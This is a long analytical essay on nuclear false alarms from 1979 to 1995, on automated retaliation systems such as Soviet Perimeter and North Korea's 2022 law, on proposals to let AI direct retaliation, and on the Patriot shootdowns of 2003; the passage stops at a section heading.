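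Brown told Carter that the system "corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way", and that a ban on connecting the test computer to the main system without warning had eliminated the possibility of a repeat. He said this in November, before anyone knew what had caused the fault, and the last attempt to reproduce it failed in February. The Air Force then took the sounder precaution of building a separate test facility away from the mountain, at a cost of $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

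The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by press reports that top American leaders had not been told. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert* (1979), William Odom, the White House aide who had forwarded Brown's report, dismissed the message as the start of a propaganda campaign. Washington's reply, which called the Soviet assertions "inaccurate and unacceptable", did not satisfy Moscow. The two governments argued about tone, though each had reason to find out how the other handled false warnings.

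### The faulty chip, June 1980

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The number soon jumped to 200. SAC telephoned the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), which had no sign of any launch. Within two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines, a precaution it took even when it knew the data were ambiguous. Twelve minutes after the first false report, the Pentagon's display also began to show missiles. It soon showed 220 that had supposedly landed, as Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

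Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had recognised the data as wrong within minutes, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the posts were receiving different numbers from one another. The incident still lasted more than half an hour. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference to end the matter and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under standing procedures, the conference led the Pacific commander's airborne command post to prepare for takeoff, and the aircraft left the ground after NORAD had confirmed that no attack was under way.

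The fault was in a 46-cent chip. To check its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other posts messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip, part of the equipment that prepared these messages, replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and stayed correct, and its staff could not see the outgoing messages. The fault had already appeared for six seconds on 28 May. Engineers added a software check after 3 June, but it failed to stop the fault from recurring on 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

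Brown told Carter that the incidents had weakened his confidence in the computers and that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause officers to ignore a real warning. NORAD changed the format of its test messages, added checks on outgoing messages and installed a display of what it was transmitting. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor reports, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. The command posts also gained a permanent secure telephone line, according to a Pentagon summary attached to Brzezinski's *Missile Warning Incident* (1980).

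The two senators wrote that the country had "in no way" been close to unleashing nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the machines' data. But they asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of false data, given the confusion after the staff recognised the error.

GAO thought the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis". Its head, Bowsher (1985), later testified in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" and that false events had not stopped. He and the senators may both be right, because they were judging how close the country came to firing weapons, while he was describing how close its forces came to reacting too soon. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, adds that the same alarm might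 have led SAC to launch its bombers if it had come during a period of high tension or alongside a Soviet missile test.

The inquiry also found that before June 1980 NORAD had kept no records of errors in its own computers and communications equipment. Its spokesmen could only estimate two or three a year. By contrast, NORAD had counted 3,703 routine display conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980, all caused by real detections by the sensors or by changes to the sensors. Brown promised Carter that officials would be "brutally honest internally" but would fix the faults with a minimum of publicity. This would have made it hard for Moscow to judge how much safer the repaired system was.

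### The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. He later said that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles and that he did not fully trust the new system, RFE/RL reported. Ground radars did not confirm the launches either, but they could have detected missiles only some minutes later, so the lack of confirmation probably did more to support his doubt than to cause it. The satellite had registered reflected sunlight as rocket flames, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

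How long Petrov took to respond is uncertain. PBS estimates that this alarm and the other three each lasted less than ten minutes, but the American alert of 3 June 1980 lasted over thirty, so the estimate is imprecise. Accounts also differ on what he did. The Arms Control Association says he refused to pass the alert to Moscow. Podvig (2025), a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that Petrov checked for visual confirmation of a launch and then reported the alarm to a higher command centre as false. Podvig warns that almost no Soviet documents on such events are available and that most evidence comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

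If Petrov had reported an attack, war would not have followed automatically. The General Staff would have had to validate the alarm and arrange a call, probably with the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. They could then have issued a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to send a launch order but did not order a launch. Normally they would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before deciding to retaliate. Backup arrangements, including the Perimeter system, existed in case the attack killed them first. Petrov's judgment still kept a false report from nervous leaders during a very tense autumn.

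Soviet engineers understood that sunlight could dazzle their satellites. They had positioned them to view American missile fields from the side, so that rising missiles would appear against black space. They also developed a second set of satellites in other orbits. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that part of the reason may have been that two satellites looking from different places are unlikely to be dazzled at once. The paper also notes that some Russians still denied that any false alarm had ever occurred. On this evidence, the designers understood the fault well, but a foreign government would have had trouble finding that out.

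### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. To Russian radars, which could measure little more than its speed and altitude, it closely resembled a Trident missile from an American submarine. Its third stage burned out below the radars' horizon and then coasted into view behind the fourth, much as a Trident's discarded first stage would trail the missile. The rocket also dropped its nosecone at about the same height and speed as a Trident would. The radar computers almost certainly raised the alarm as their programmers had intended.

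The rocket was flying away from Russia, but this did not rule out an attack. It crossed the path that missiles from the main American fields would take to Moscow, and a high-altitude nuclear explosion there could blind the radars before a larger attack. President Boris Yeltsin helped assess the alarm and said he had activated Russia's mobile nuclear command system, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). The main evidence against an attack came from Russian satellites, which showed no launches from the American missile fields. Russia had no comparable view of the oceans where Trident submarines patrolled, which may explain why its leaders tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert.

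Russia has never released official details, so outsiders don't know who first doubted the warning. Russian experts argued that the outcome proved their system worked. If the government learned that it needed better coverage, it did not act on that for years. By 2000, Russia had lost an important radar in Latvia, and most of its older warning satellites had failed. Its satellites could then watch the American missile fields for at most 17 hours a day.

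Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use on receipt of "reliable data" about ballistic missiles attacking Russia or its allies. In 2024 the government extended this to data about massive launches of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks these provisions may be meant to make an attacker less certain, and that the actual procedure probably still favours waiting.

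### How much an alarm proves

When attacks are very rare, even an excellent warning system will give mostly false alarms. Suppose a system catches 99.9% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, and an attack comes on 1 day in a million. Over a million days, the system will almost certainly catch the one attack and give about 100 false alarms, so about 1 alarm in 101 is real.

The general formula is Bayes' rule, where *p* is the chance of an attack on a given day, *d* the share of attacks that the system catches and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack:

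chance that an alarm is real = (*p* × *d*) / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

| Situation | Daily chance of attack | Daily chance of false alarm | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet period | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1% |
| Quiet period, better system | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 50% |
| Crisis, original system | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 91% |

Cutting false alarms a hundredfold would be a great engineering success, but an alarm in quiet times would still be only 50% likely to be real. A crisis changes that likelihood much more, even though the warning system is the same. Nobody can measure the daily chance of a nuclear attack, so estimating it is a political judgment. If leaders wrongly believe that the chance is 1 in 1,000 when it is 1 in a million, they will treat an alarm as 91% likely to be real when the right figure is 1%. Software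 that misreads a rival's troop movements could cause that mistake without affecting the warning system. In November 1979 any bias was in the safer direction, because relations were calm enough for officers to be sceptical from the start.

The real American system gave false alarms more often than the imaginary one. Hart and Goldwater's October 1980 report lists four threat assessment conferences since January 1979, about one every 160 days, and none was caused by an attack. At that false-alarm rate, and with the same 99.9% catch rate, only about 14% of alarms would be real, even in the crisis.

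A second sensor helps a great deal in judging whether an alarm is real. Suppose that in the crisis the satellites raise an alarm but the radars, which would detect 99% of real attacks, detect nothing. The chance that the attack is real falls from 91% to about 9%. The officers reasoned in roughly this way in 1979 and 1980. This reasoning works only if the two sensors fail independently and any missiles have had time to reach the radars' field of view.

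### Whether AI would have rejected these alarms

Supporters of AI in early warning expect it to combine more sensors and filter out errors like these. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2026), Agahi describes how software could merge satellite, radar and intelligence data faster than analysts can, compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, and spot odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. If it also spared officers some of the thousands of routine conferences, they might take the rest more seriously.

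Of these false alarms, the one in 1983 is the one machine learning is most likely to have prevented. A program trained on many examples of sunlight reflecting off clouds would probably have distinguished it from rocket flames. But the Soviet satellites were new, so the program would have had few examples to learn from. In 1980, American satellites already compared heat sources with recorded Soviet launches, and they still produced many detections that officers had to rule out.

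AI would have made less difference to the other three false warnings. In June 1980 NORAD's analysis was correct, but the chip then corrupted the messages. Ordinary error-checking code was the right remedy. In 1995 the rocket matched a Trident missile in speed and altitude. Agahi describes a machine-learning program, under development for the US Space Force in 2024, that uses these among other features to recognise missiles. Better software might have connected the rocket's track with a known research range, but it could not have given Russia's satellites the view of the oceans they lacked. In 1979 a program with access to live sensor data would have detected that the data did not match the display, but the officers found this themselves within a minute.

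The critics' first argument is that a learning system has no real example of a large nuclear missile attack to study, because nobody has recorded one. Supporters can answer that armed forces have recorded plenty of launches, and that a missile flies the same way in a test as in a war. American satellites reportedly detected every Scud missile that Iraq fired in the Gulf War. Recorded launches can help a system detect missiles, but they do not solve the problem of recognising an attack. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from a submarine as part of troop training, and one appeared to be on a course that could end in the United States. The detection was correct, but the Americans still had to convene a threat assessment conference.

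Developers can make up for the lack of real attack data by using simulated attacks, but this would make an accident like that of 1979 more dangerous. A program trained on simulations would readily classify leaked test data as a real attack. Separating test computers from live ones, as NORAD eventually did, would therefore matter more than before.

Critics also say that learned systems fail on unfamiliar events, and false alarms are often unfamiliar. Fixed rules have the same weakness, as the Russian radars showed, and people can be wrong too. Petrov asked why anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. A program trained only on sensor data could not have taken motives into account. His reasoning was good in 1983, but it is not a safe general rule, because the attack Russia feared in 1995 would have begun with a single missile.

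The objection about confidence scores is the strongest. Suppose developers train a program on data in which half the days have attacks, and it has the same error rates as the imaginary system in the base-rate example. When it raises an alarm, it will report a 99.99% probability of attack, but in a quiet period the true probability is about 1%. The error comes entirely from the proportion of attacks in the training data. Engineers know how to correct for this, but they need an estimate of how likely an attack is, and the officer who sees "99.99%" may not know which estimate they used. Petrov could doubt his satellites because he knew they were new and knew what they were supposed to detect.

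The old machines were not transparent either. NORAD could not see its own outgoing messages, and nobody ever reproduced the 1979 failure. Officers caught the errors because they could check the sensors by a separate route, and designers could keep such a route alongside an AI system. But the more fully software merges the data into one picture, the easier it is to drop the separate feeds as redundant. In 1985 Bowsher listed as a defect that NORAD and the other command posts processed the same data differently and might reach different assessments. It was one, but different numbers on different screens had also helped officers recognise the false alarm of June 1980.

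A government could safely measure how often a warning program raises false alarms by running it on years of recorded sensor data, with no connection to any command post. It would learn much less about whether the program would miss an attack, since the recordings contain none. Hart and Goldwater described the balance between missing a launch and giving officers too many irrelevant detections as "a continuing problem", and a program trained to raise fewer alarms could get that balance wrong for years before anyone noticed.

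## Automatic nuclear retaliation

If a leader doubts a missile warning and waits for better evidence, a real attack could kill the leader and cut the command links before anyone orders retaliation. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system, so that its surviving missiles could still strike back. Its builders say that it made war less likely, but whether they are right depends largely on how automatic it really is.

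### How Perimeter reportedly works

Most public knowledge of Perimeter comes from two accounts. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system and with American officials who confirmed key details. Bruce Blair was himself a former launch officer for American missiles. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, interviewed Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the Soviet missile forces who had helped build it. Together they describe this sequence:

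1. In a crisis, the General Staff switches the system on by sending a message to a radio bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. If they register an explosion, the equipment checks whether its links to the General Staff still work. If they do, and no further signs of attack follow for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, the system shuts down, because living leaders can give the orders themselves.
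4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to the crew in the bunker, whatever their rank.
5. If the order goes out, a buried antenna transmits it to special rockets up to 600 miles away. These take off and, during a flight of about 30 minutes, broadcast the order to the nuclear missiles below, which can fire without their local crews.

The evidence is strongest for the last step, because American intelligence tracked a test of it on 13 November 1984. A rocket launched from the Kapustin Yar range relayed a launch order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a target area in Kamchatka. The two launches were 40 minutes apart and looked like an ordinary test.

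The evidence about the crew is much thinner. In Blair's version, a small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures" and everything else is automatic. Yarynich told Thompson that the crew could launch but did not have to, and that the high command had rejected several earlier designs with no human involvement. The Independent's *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman*, a review of a history of the late arms race, supports his account of the designs. It reports that Soviet leaders considered a computer that would order retaliation by itself, dropped the idea, and in 1985 introduced Perimeter with fairly junior officers in bunkers. The legend of a machine that could end the world by itself therefore seems to describe the rejected design. The confusion persists because people now also use that design's name, "Dead Hand", for Perimeter.

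Accounts of the system's present state are second-hand. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia kept it on combat alert at all times. Thompson said in a radio interview carried by KPBS (2009) that it was still in place but, as far as he understood, not switched on. The two statements may be compatible, since a system can be ready for use without being active. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) cites an interview in which Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, said that Perimeter was working and had been improved. None of these accounts describes the system as using machine learning.

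### Why its builders thought it safer

Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. After the United States began installing Pershing II missiles in West Germany in late 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and the first explosions. With Perimeter, a leader facing an ambiguous warning could switch the system on and wait. If the warning was false, nothing would explode and the system would stand down. A nuclear explosion on one's own territory is also much easier to confirm than a distant launch.

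A simple calculation shows why this could work. Let *q* be the chance that a warning is real and *s* the chance that retaliation will still happen if the leader waits. Suppose the leader considers a failure to retaliate exactly as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake. Launching at once then looks better only if

*q* × (1 − *s*) > 1 − *q*, which is the same as *q* > 1 / (2 − *s*).

If waiting would certainly make retaliation impossible (*s* = 0), this leader launches whenever the warning is more than 50% likely to be real. With a backup that works 95% of the time, the threshold rises to about 95%. In the previous section's crisis example, an alarm was 91% likely to be real, so the leader would launch unless there was a backup.

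The calculation leaves out other reasons to launch quickly, such as destroying enemy missiles before they take off. It also assumes that a leader with only minutes to decide will remember the backup and trust it. The historical evidence for the theory is weak. It consists mainly of statements made decades later by two former insiders, one of whom was defending his own work, and there is no known case of a Soviet leader choosing to wait because of Perimeter. The system entered service in 1985, too late to help with the satellite alarm of 1983, although parts of it may have existed earlier.

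### A wrong trigger and a secret deterrent

Perimeter needs two physical signs of an attack, an explosion and a loss of contact, which protects it against the failure of a single sensor. But one nuclear explosion near Moscow, whether from an accident, a terrorist bomb or a limited strike, could produce both signs while most of the country's leaders were alive elsewhere. Contact can also fail for ordinary reasons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* describes reports that Russia's central command system periodically dropped into a neutral mode in which it could not send orders, and that missile units occasionally reported being in "combat mode" when they should not have been. The main system could prevent an accidental launch in those cases, and Russian officials denied that their controls were weakening.

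When Thompson asked about a chain of such failures, Yarynich answered that there would still be a human hand to stop it. The decision would fall to an officer in a sealed bunker whose instruments all indicated that the country had been destroyed. Petrov could doubt his satellites in 1983 partly because other evidence was coming, whereas the bunker crew would be waiting for a call from people presumed dead. Yarynich could not say whether he would launch. His uncertainty is reassuring if the signals are false, but it also means that retaliation was never guaranteed.

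Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know, but that it clearly rises in a crisis, which is when leaders would switch Perimeter on. The system therefore reduces the danger of a hasty launch on a false warning but adds a risk of accidental launch that nobody outside Russia, and perhaps nobody inside it, can estimate.

The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret from the United States, which it might have deterred. Yuli Kvitsinsky, the lead Soviet arms negotiator at the time, said that nobody had told him about it. George Shultz, President Reagan's secretary of state, had never heard of it. The Soviets kept it secret partly because they feared the Americans would find a way to disable it, and Perimeter could restrain Soviet generals without the Americans knowing about it. But an American planner who didn't know about Perimeter might have believed that killing the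 Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation. The United States told Moscow about its own arrangements for such an attack, which included aircraft whose crews could launch missiles if the ground command posts were destroyed.

Information about the system eventually reached Washington. *Dead Hand Revealed* (2010) reports that Vitalii Kataev, a former adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee, described it in interviews that were declassified only in 2009. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) explains that the interviews were part of a 1995 study by a Pentagon contractor. Yet when Thompson mentioned the system to James Woolsey, who had been running the CIA when Blair's article appeared, Woolsey reacted as if it were news to him. He may have been hiding what he knew. If not,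 the knowledge failed to reach the head of the CIA even though Americans had tracked the test, published an article about it and commissioned a study.

### North Korea's law of September 2022

Under a public law that North Korea passed on 8 September 2022, if an attack endangers its nuclear "command and control system", "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". Lincoln Daily News' *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law* quotes this wording from state media's English version. We Are The Mighty quotes more of the law, under which the targets include "the starting point of provocation and the command" and the strike follows a plan decided in advance.

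The clause's purpose is fairly clear. According to Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, South Korea and the United States have practised "decapitation" strikes against the North's leadership, and the clause signals that such a strike would not prevent a nuclear response. How the retaliation would work is unclear. "Automatically" could equally mean that a machine launches the missiles or that officers have standing orders to fire if they lose contact with Kim Jong Un. The quoted text does not mention sensors, computers or AI. The same law gives Kim "monolithic command" over the nuclear forces, which is consistent with an automatic strike only if he has approved the plan beforehand or lets someone else carry it out.

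The phrase "placed in danger" in the North Korean clause is even vaguer. Perimeter reportedly requires a nuclear explosion and a loss of communications. Read literally, the North Korean clause requires neither of these, nor Kim's death. A conventional missile that hit a communications centre during a border clash might be enough to trigger it, and perhaps a cyberattack would be too. The clause does not specify who judges whether the danger is real. The law creates a "state nuclear forces command organization" to assist Kim, but APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* predicts that this body's role will remain nominal. It also concludes that the automatic-strike clause greatly increases the risk of nuclear use through accident or miscalculation.

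38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) relates the clause to a problem specific to Kim's government. He wants his arsenal to survive and be usable in war, but his rule concentrates power in one man. Delegating launch authority makes retaliation more certain but gives a subordinate control of nuclear weapons. A promise of automatic retaliation is attractive because it avoids this choice on paper, though in practice a person or a machine must still be able to launch the weapons. Foreign planners cannot tell from the text which it is, and that may suit Kim, since the threat works on anyone who thinks it might be true.

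### An American "dead hand"

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, proposed in 2019 that the United States might need its own automatic system. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States and a submarine-launched one about 15, but a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive in six. They argued that a president could not take in a warning, choose a response and transmit it in that time. They therefore suggested that the president decide in advance how to respond to various attacks, and that AI then detect an attack, pick the matching response and direct it.

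They also considered three alternatives: building forces that could better survive a first strike, striking first on intelligence of an imminent attack, and placing American missiles close enough to rivals to push them into arms control. They conceded that AI has failed many times and that a nuclear war offers no chance to learn by repetition. They wrote that their main concern was not which option the country chose, as long as it dealt with the shrinking time to respond.

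Five years later they restated the idea in more detail in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. In manual mode, the system would process warnings faster and remind the president of the choice made in peacetime. In automatic mode, it would carry out that choice. The president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary. Several algorithms of different design would assess the data at each step, and a person would step in if their results differed.

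Lowther and McGiffin compare their system with Perimeter, but their system's automatic mode would respond to inbound weapons, whereas Perimeter waits for explosions. Perimeter's builders considered that wait its main benefit. An American president who switched to automatic could respond faster but could no longer wait out a false alarm. The requirement that several algorithms agree would help with faults in a single program, but much less if all of them received the same bad data, as with the simulated attack that got into NORAD's display in 1979. If the algorithms disagreed, a person would have to decide in the few minutes that Lowther and McGiffin consider too short.

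O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputed that Russia's new weapons leave so little time to respond. The Avangard, a warhead that glides and manoeuvres towards its target, is slower over long distances than an ordinary ballistic missile and so gives leaders more warning. Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, can threaten ports but could not reach the headquarters of US Strategic Command in Nebraska. The danger from cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington is real, but has existed for decades.

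O'Brien supported using AI to sort intelligence. In 1962 American analysts had photographs of a Soviet ship loading at a nuclear storage site and later unloading in Cuba, but did not connect them until January 1963, after the missile crisis. Software might have made the connection in time. He doubted that a machine should decide on retaliation, because an adversary will feed false data to sensors before a war and attack the sensors once it starts. A program playing the board game Go, by contrast, always has accurate data on where the pieces are. To address the original problem, he recommended mobile command posts, in-flight refuelling for the president's aircraft, and sealed letters aboard submarines telling captains what to do if the government has been destroyed.

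His remedies fit the problem better than faster software does, because they let the president or a successor survive long enough to decide. They still carry risks, since a sealed letter is also an order written in advance, and a captain might wrongly decide it was time to open it.

Some of the other replies were less substantial. Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener, whom Lowther and McGiffin quote, complained about critics who stop at "that's crazy" and supporters who call for an automated system without specifying it. No administration has publicly adopted the proposal, and the May 2026 pledge to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" appears to exclude it. Supporters could still argue that the system keeps a human in the loop because the president would choose its responses in peacetime.

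### Automation as a threat

Perimeter and the American proposal are meant to deter a nuclear attack. A state could also use automation to get its way in a conventional war. The logic resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins if the other driver is sane. Nuclear threats between well-armed states are hard to believe because carrying them out would be suicidal, but a computer programmed to launch would do so regardless of the consequences.

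In *Delegating Destruction* (2026), Joshua Schwartz of Carnegie Mellon University and Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania tested whether such threats work. They asked British members of parliament and members of the public to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops in Estonia. In one version he keeps control of the decision, and in the other he announces that AI will launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detect NATO missiles or aircraft. In both versions British and American intelligence confirm his orders, and in the automated one they also confirm that the system is on.

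The researchers ran the experiment three times. In 2023, they stressed that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. They dropped this wording from the two later runs because it might have exaggerated the effect.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person saw | One | One | Both, in random order |
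| Perceived chance that Russia goes nuclear if NATO acts | 12.3 points higher with automation (p < 0.001) | Significantly higher | About 39% either way |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower with automation (p < 0.05) | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower (p ≈ 0.02) |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant difference |

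A p-value of 0.02 means that, if automation made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 2% of the time. The finding on the politicians' support is therefore suggestive, but it comes from 117 people's answers to one of several questions. In the first public sample, 20% strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary one. Support for defying Putin to defend Estonia was still between 42% and 47%.

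The results only partly fit the theory, which predicts that people back down because they find the automated threat more credible. The public did find it more credible, but backed down significantly more in only one of the two samples. The members of parliament backed down more without finding it more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought it easier to justify a retreat to voters. They proposed these explanations after the fact, and the experiment did not test them. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), their article for general readers, reports that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, but does not separate the politicians from the public in that passage.

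The researchers expected automation to disadvantage the threatening state by making people in the target country more afraid of it and more willing to spend on defence. The first sample showed no significant increase in either, perhaps because fear of Russia was already so high in both versions. But the study covers one imaginary crisis, and it removes the question of whether the machine exists and is switched on, which would be the hardest question in a real crisis. The researchers recommend further research on this, and they say plainly that states should not build such systems.

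A survey of the people under threat cannot show whether Moscow or Pyongyang thinks this way. Perimeter was certainly not built for coercion, since a threat cannot coerce people who don't know about it. North Korea's law fits better because it is public, although its stated trigger is an attack on the North's own command system. Still, the experiment shows why it is hard to judge how well a government understands the danger from how cautious it is. A government that automates its nuclear forces may be ignorant of the danger, or it may have studied the danger closely and want to frighten others with it. The second kind of government could do well on the tests of acknowledgement, explanation and practice by admitting the risk, explaining it step by step and designing its forces accordingly, even though this would make everyone less safe.

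Such a government would also have a motive to weaken its own safeguards. An officer who can refuse to launch protects against a false alarm, but also gives the adversary reason to think the threat is a bluff. Removing such officers would make the threat more convincing, but would leave fewer people able to stop a mistaken launch.

Even a calculating government would have trouble knowing how much risk it was taking. To use the danger as leverage, it must keep the chance of an accident high enough to frighten the other side but low enough to accept. That requires measuring how often the system would trigger falsely in wartime, with damaged sensors, broken communication links and an enemy who may be feeding it false data. Peacetime tests can provide only part of that information. The government could understand why its threat is frightening and still misjudge the chance of an accident by a factor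 of a hundred.

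## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the Minab strike of 2026

Peacetime trials cannot fully reproduce the conditions that automated systems face in combat. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Britain and the United States published much of what their investigators found. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two American cruise missiles hit a school in the southern town of Minab. The Pentagon had not released its findings on the strike by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

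Patriot could launch missiles by itself, while the Maven software that American planners used before the Minab strike only recommended targets. The two cases therefore give some evidence on whether an armed force applies what it learns about one kind of system to another.

### How Patriot selects a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. The radar tracks objects, and a computer compares their flight paths with stored descriptions of threats. The battery also sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer with a code. In 2003 coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4.

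John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, explains the system's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The manufacturer, Raytheon, has described the system as automated with a "man-in-the-loop" override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. The Pentagon, however, describes an operator who can only override the system as "on the loop".

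Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system designed to fight a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where there are many friendly aircraft. Hawley's early studies found that its program handled ambiguous cases badly, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews used it in the Gulf War of 1991 because Iraq's Scud missiles left them too little time to control each step. Hawley thought Patriot's apparent success made the Army overconfident, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. He warned of the danger in a 1992 paper, but it had no effect. After the 2003 shootdowns, one of the Army's investigators told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

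### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The Tornado did not answer the identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen instantly.

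The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) traces the shootdown to many causes. The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles worldwide and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The British board thought the criteria should have been based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. If the crew had waited, the aircraft's changing path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it. But the US Army trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and gave them little practice in recognising false alarms.

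Several other safeguards failed at the same time. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded, so it could not challenge the aircraft in that mode. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. With a wider view of the air traffic, the battery's crew might well have recognised a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

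US Central Command emphasised the transponder and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", without negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), the British minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that the shootdown had no single cause. Both governments agreed that the crew had followed the rules. A person had approved the shot, but had little information beyond the computer's classification.

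Commanders then tried to add a human check. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone returned it to "ready". On 2 April, near Karbala in central Iraq, the system reported a ballistic missile. By Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference had produced a false track. The officer in charge at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it neared the supposed missile, detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

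Central Command's public summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different account. According to the summary, two batteries and the command centre mistook the aircraft itself for a missile and became more confident as their reports agreed, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary did not explain how they had confused an aircraft with something much faster. Hawley's account does, which makes it more convincing on that point, though he was not on the board of inquiry. If he is right, the precaution taken after the first shootdown created a new way for missiles to be fired by accident.

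The agreement between the batteries was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because interference could have affected both radars. According to Hawley, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight, which Hawley thought was unfair. Central Command later said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### What the inquiries changed

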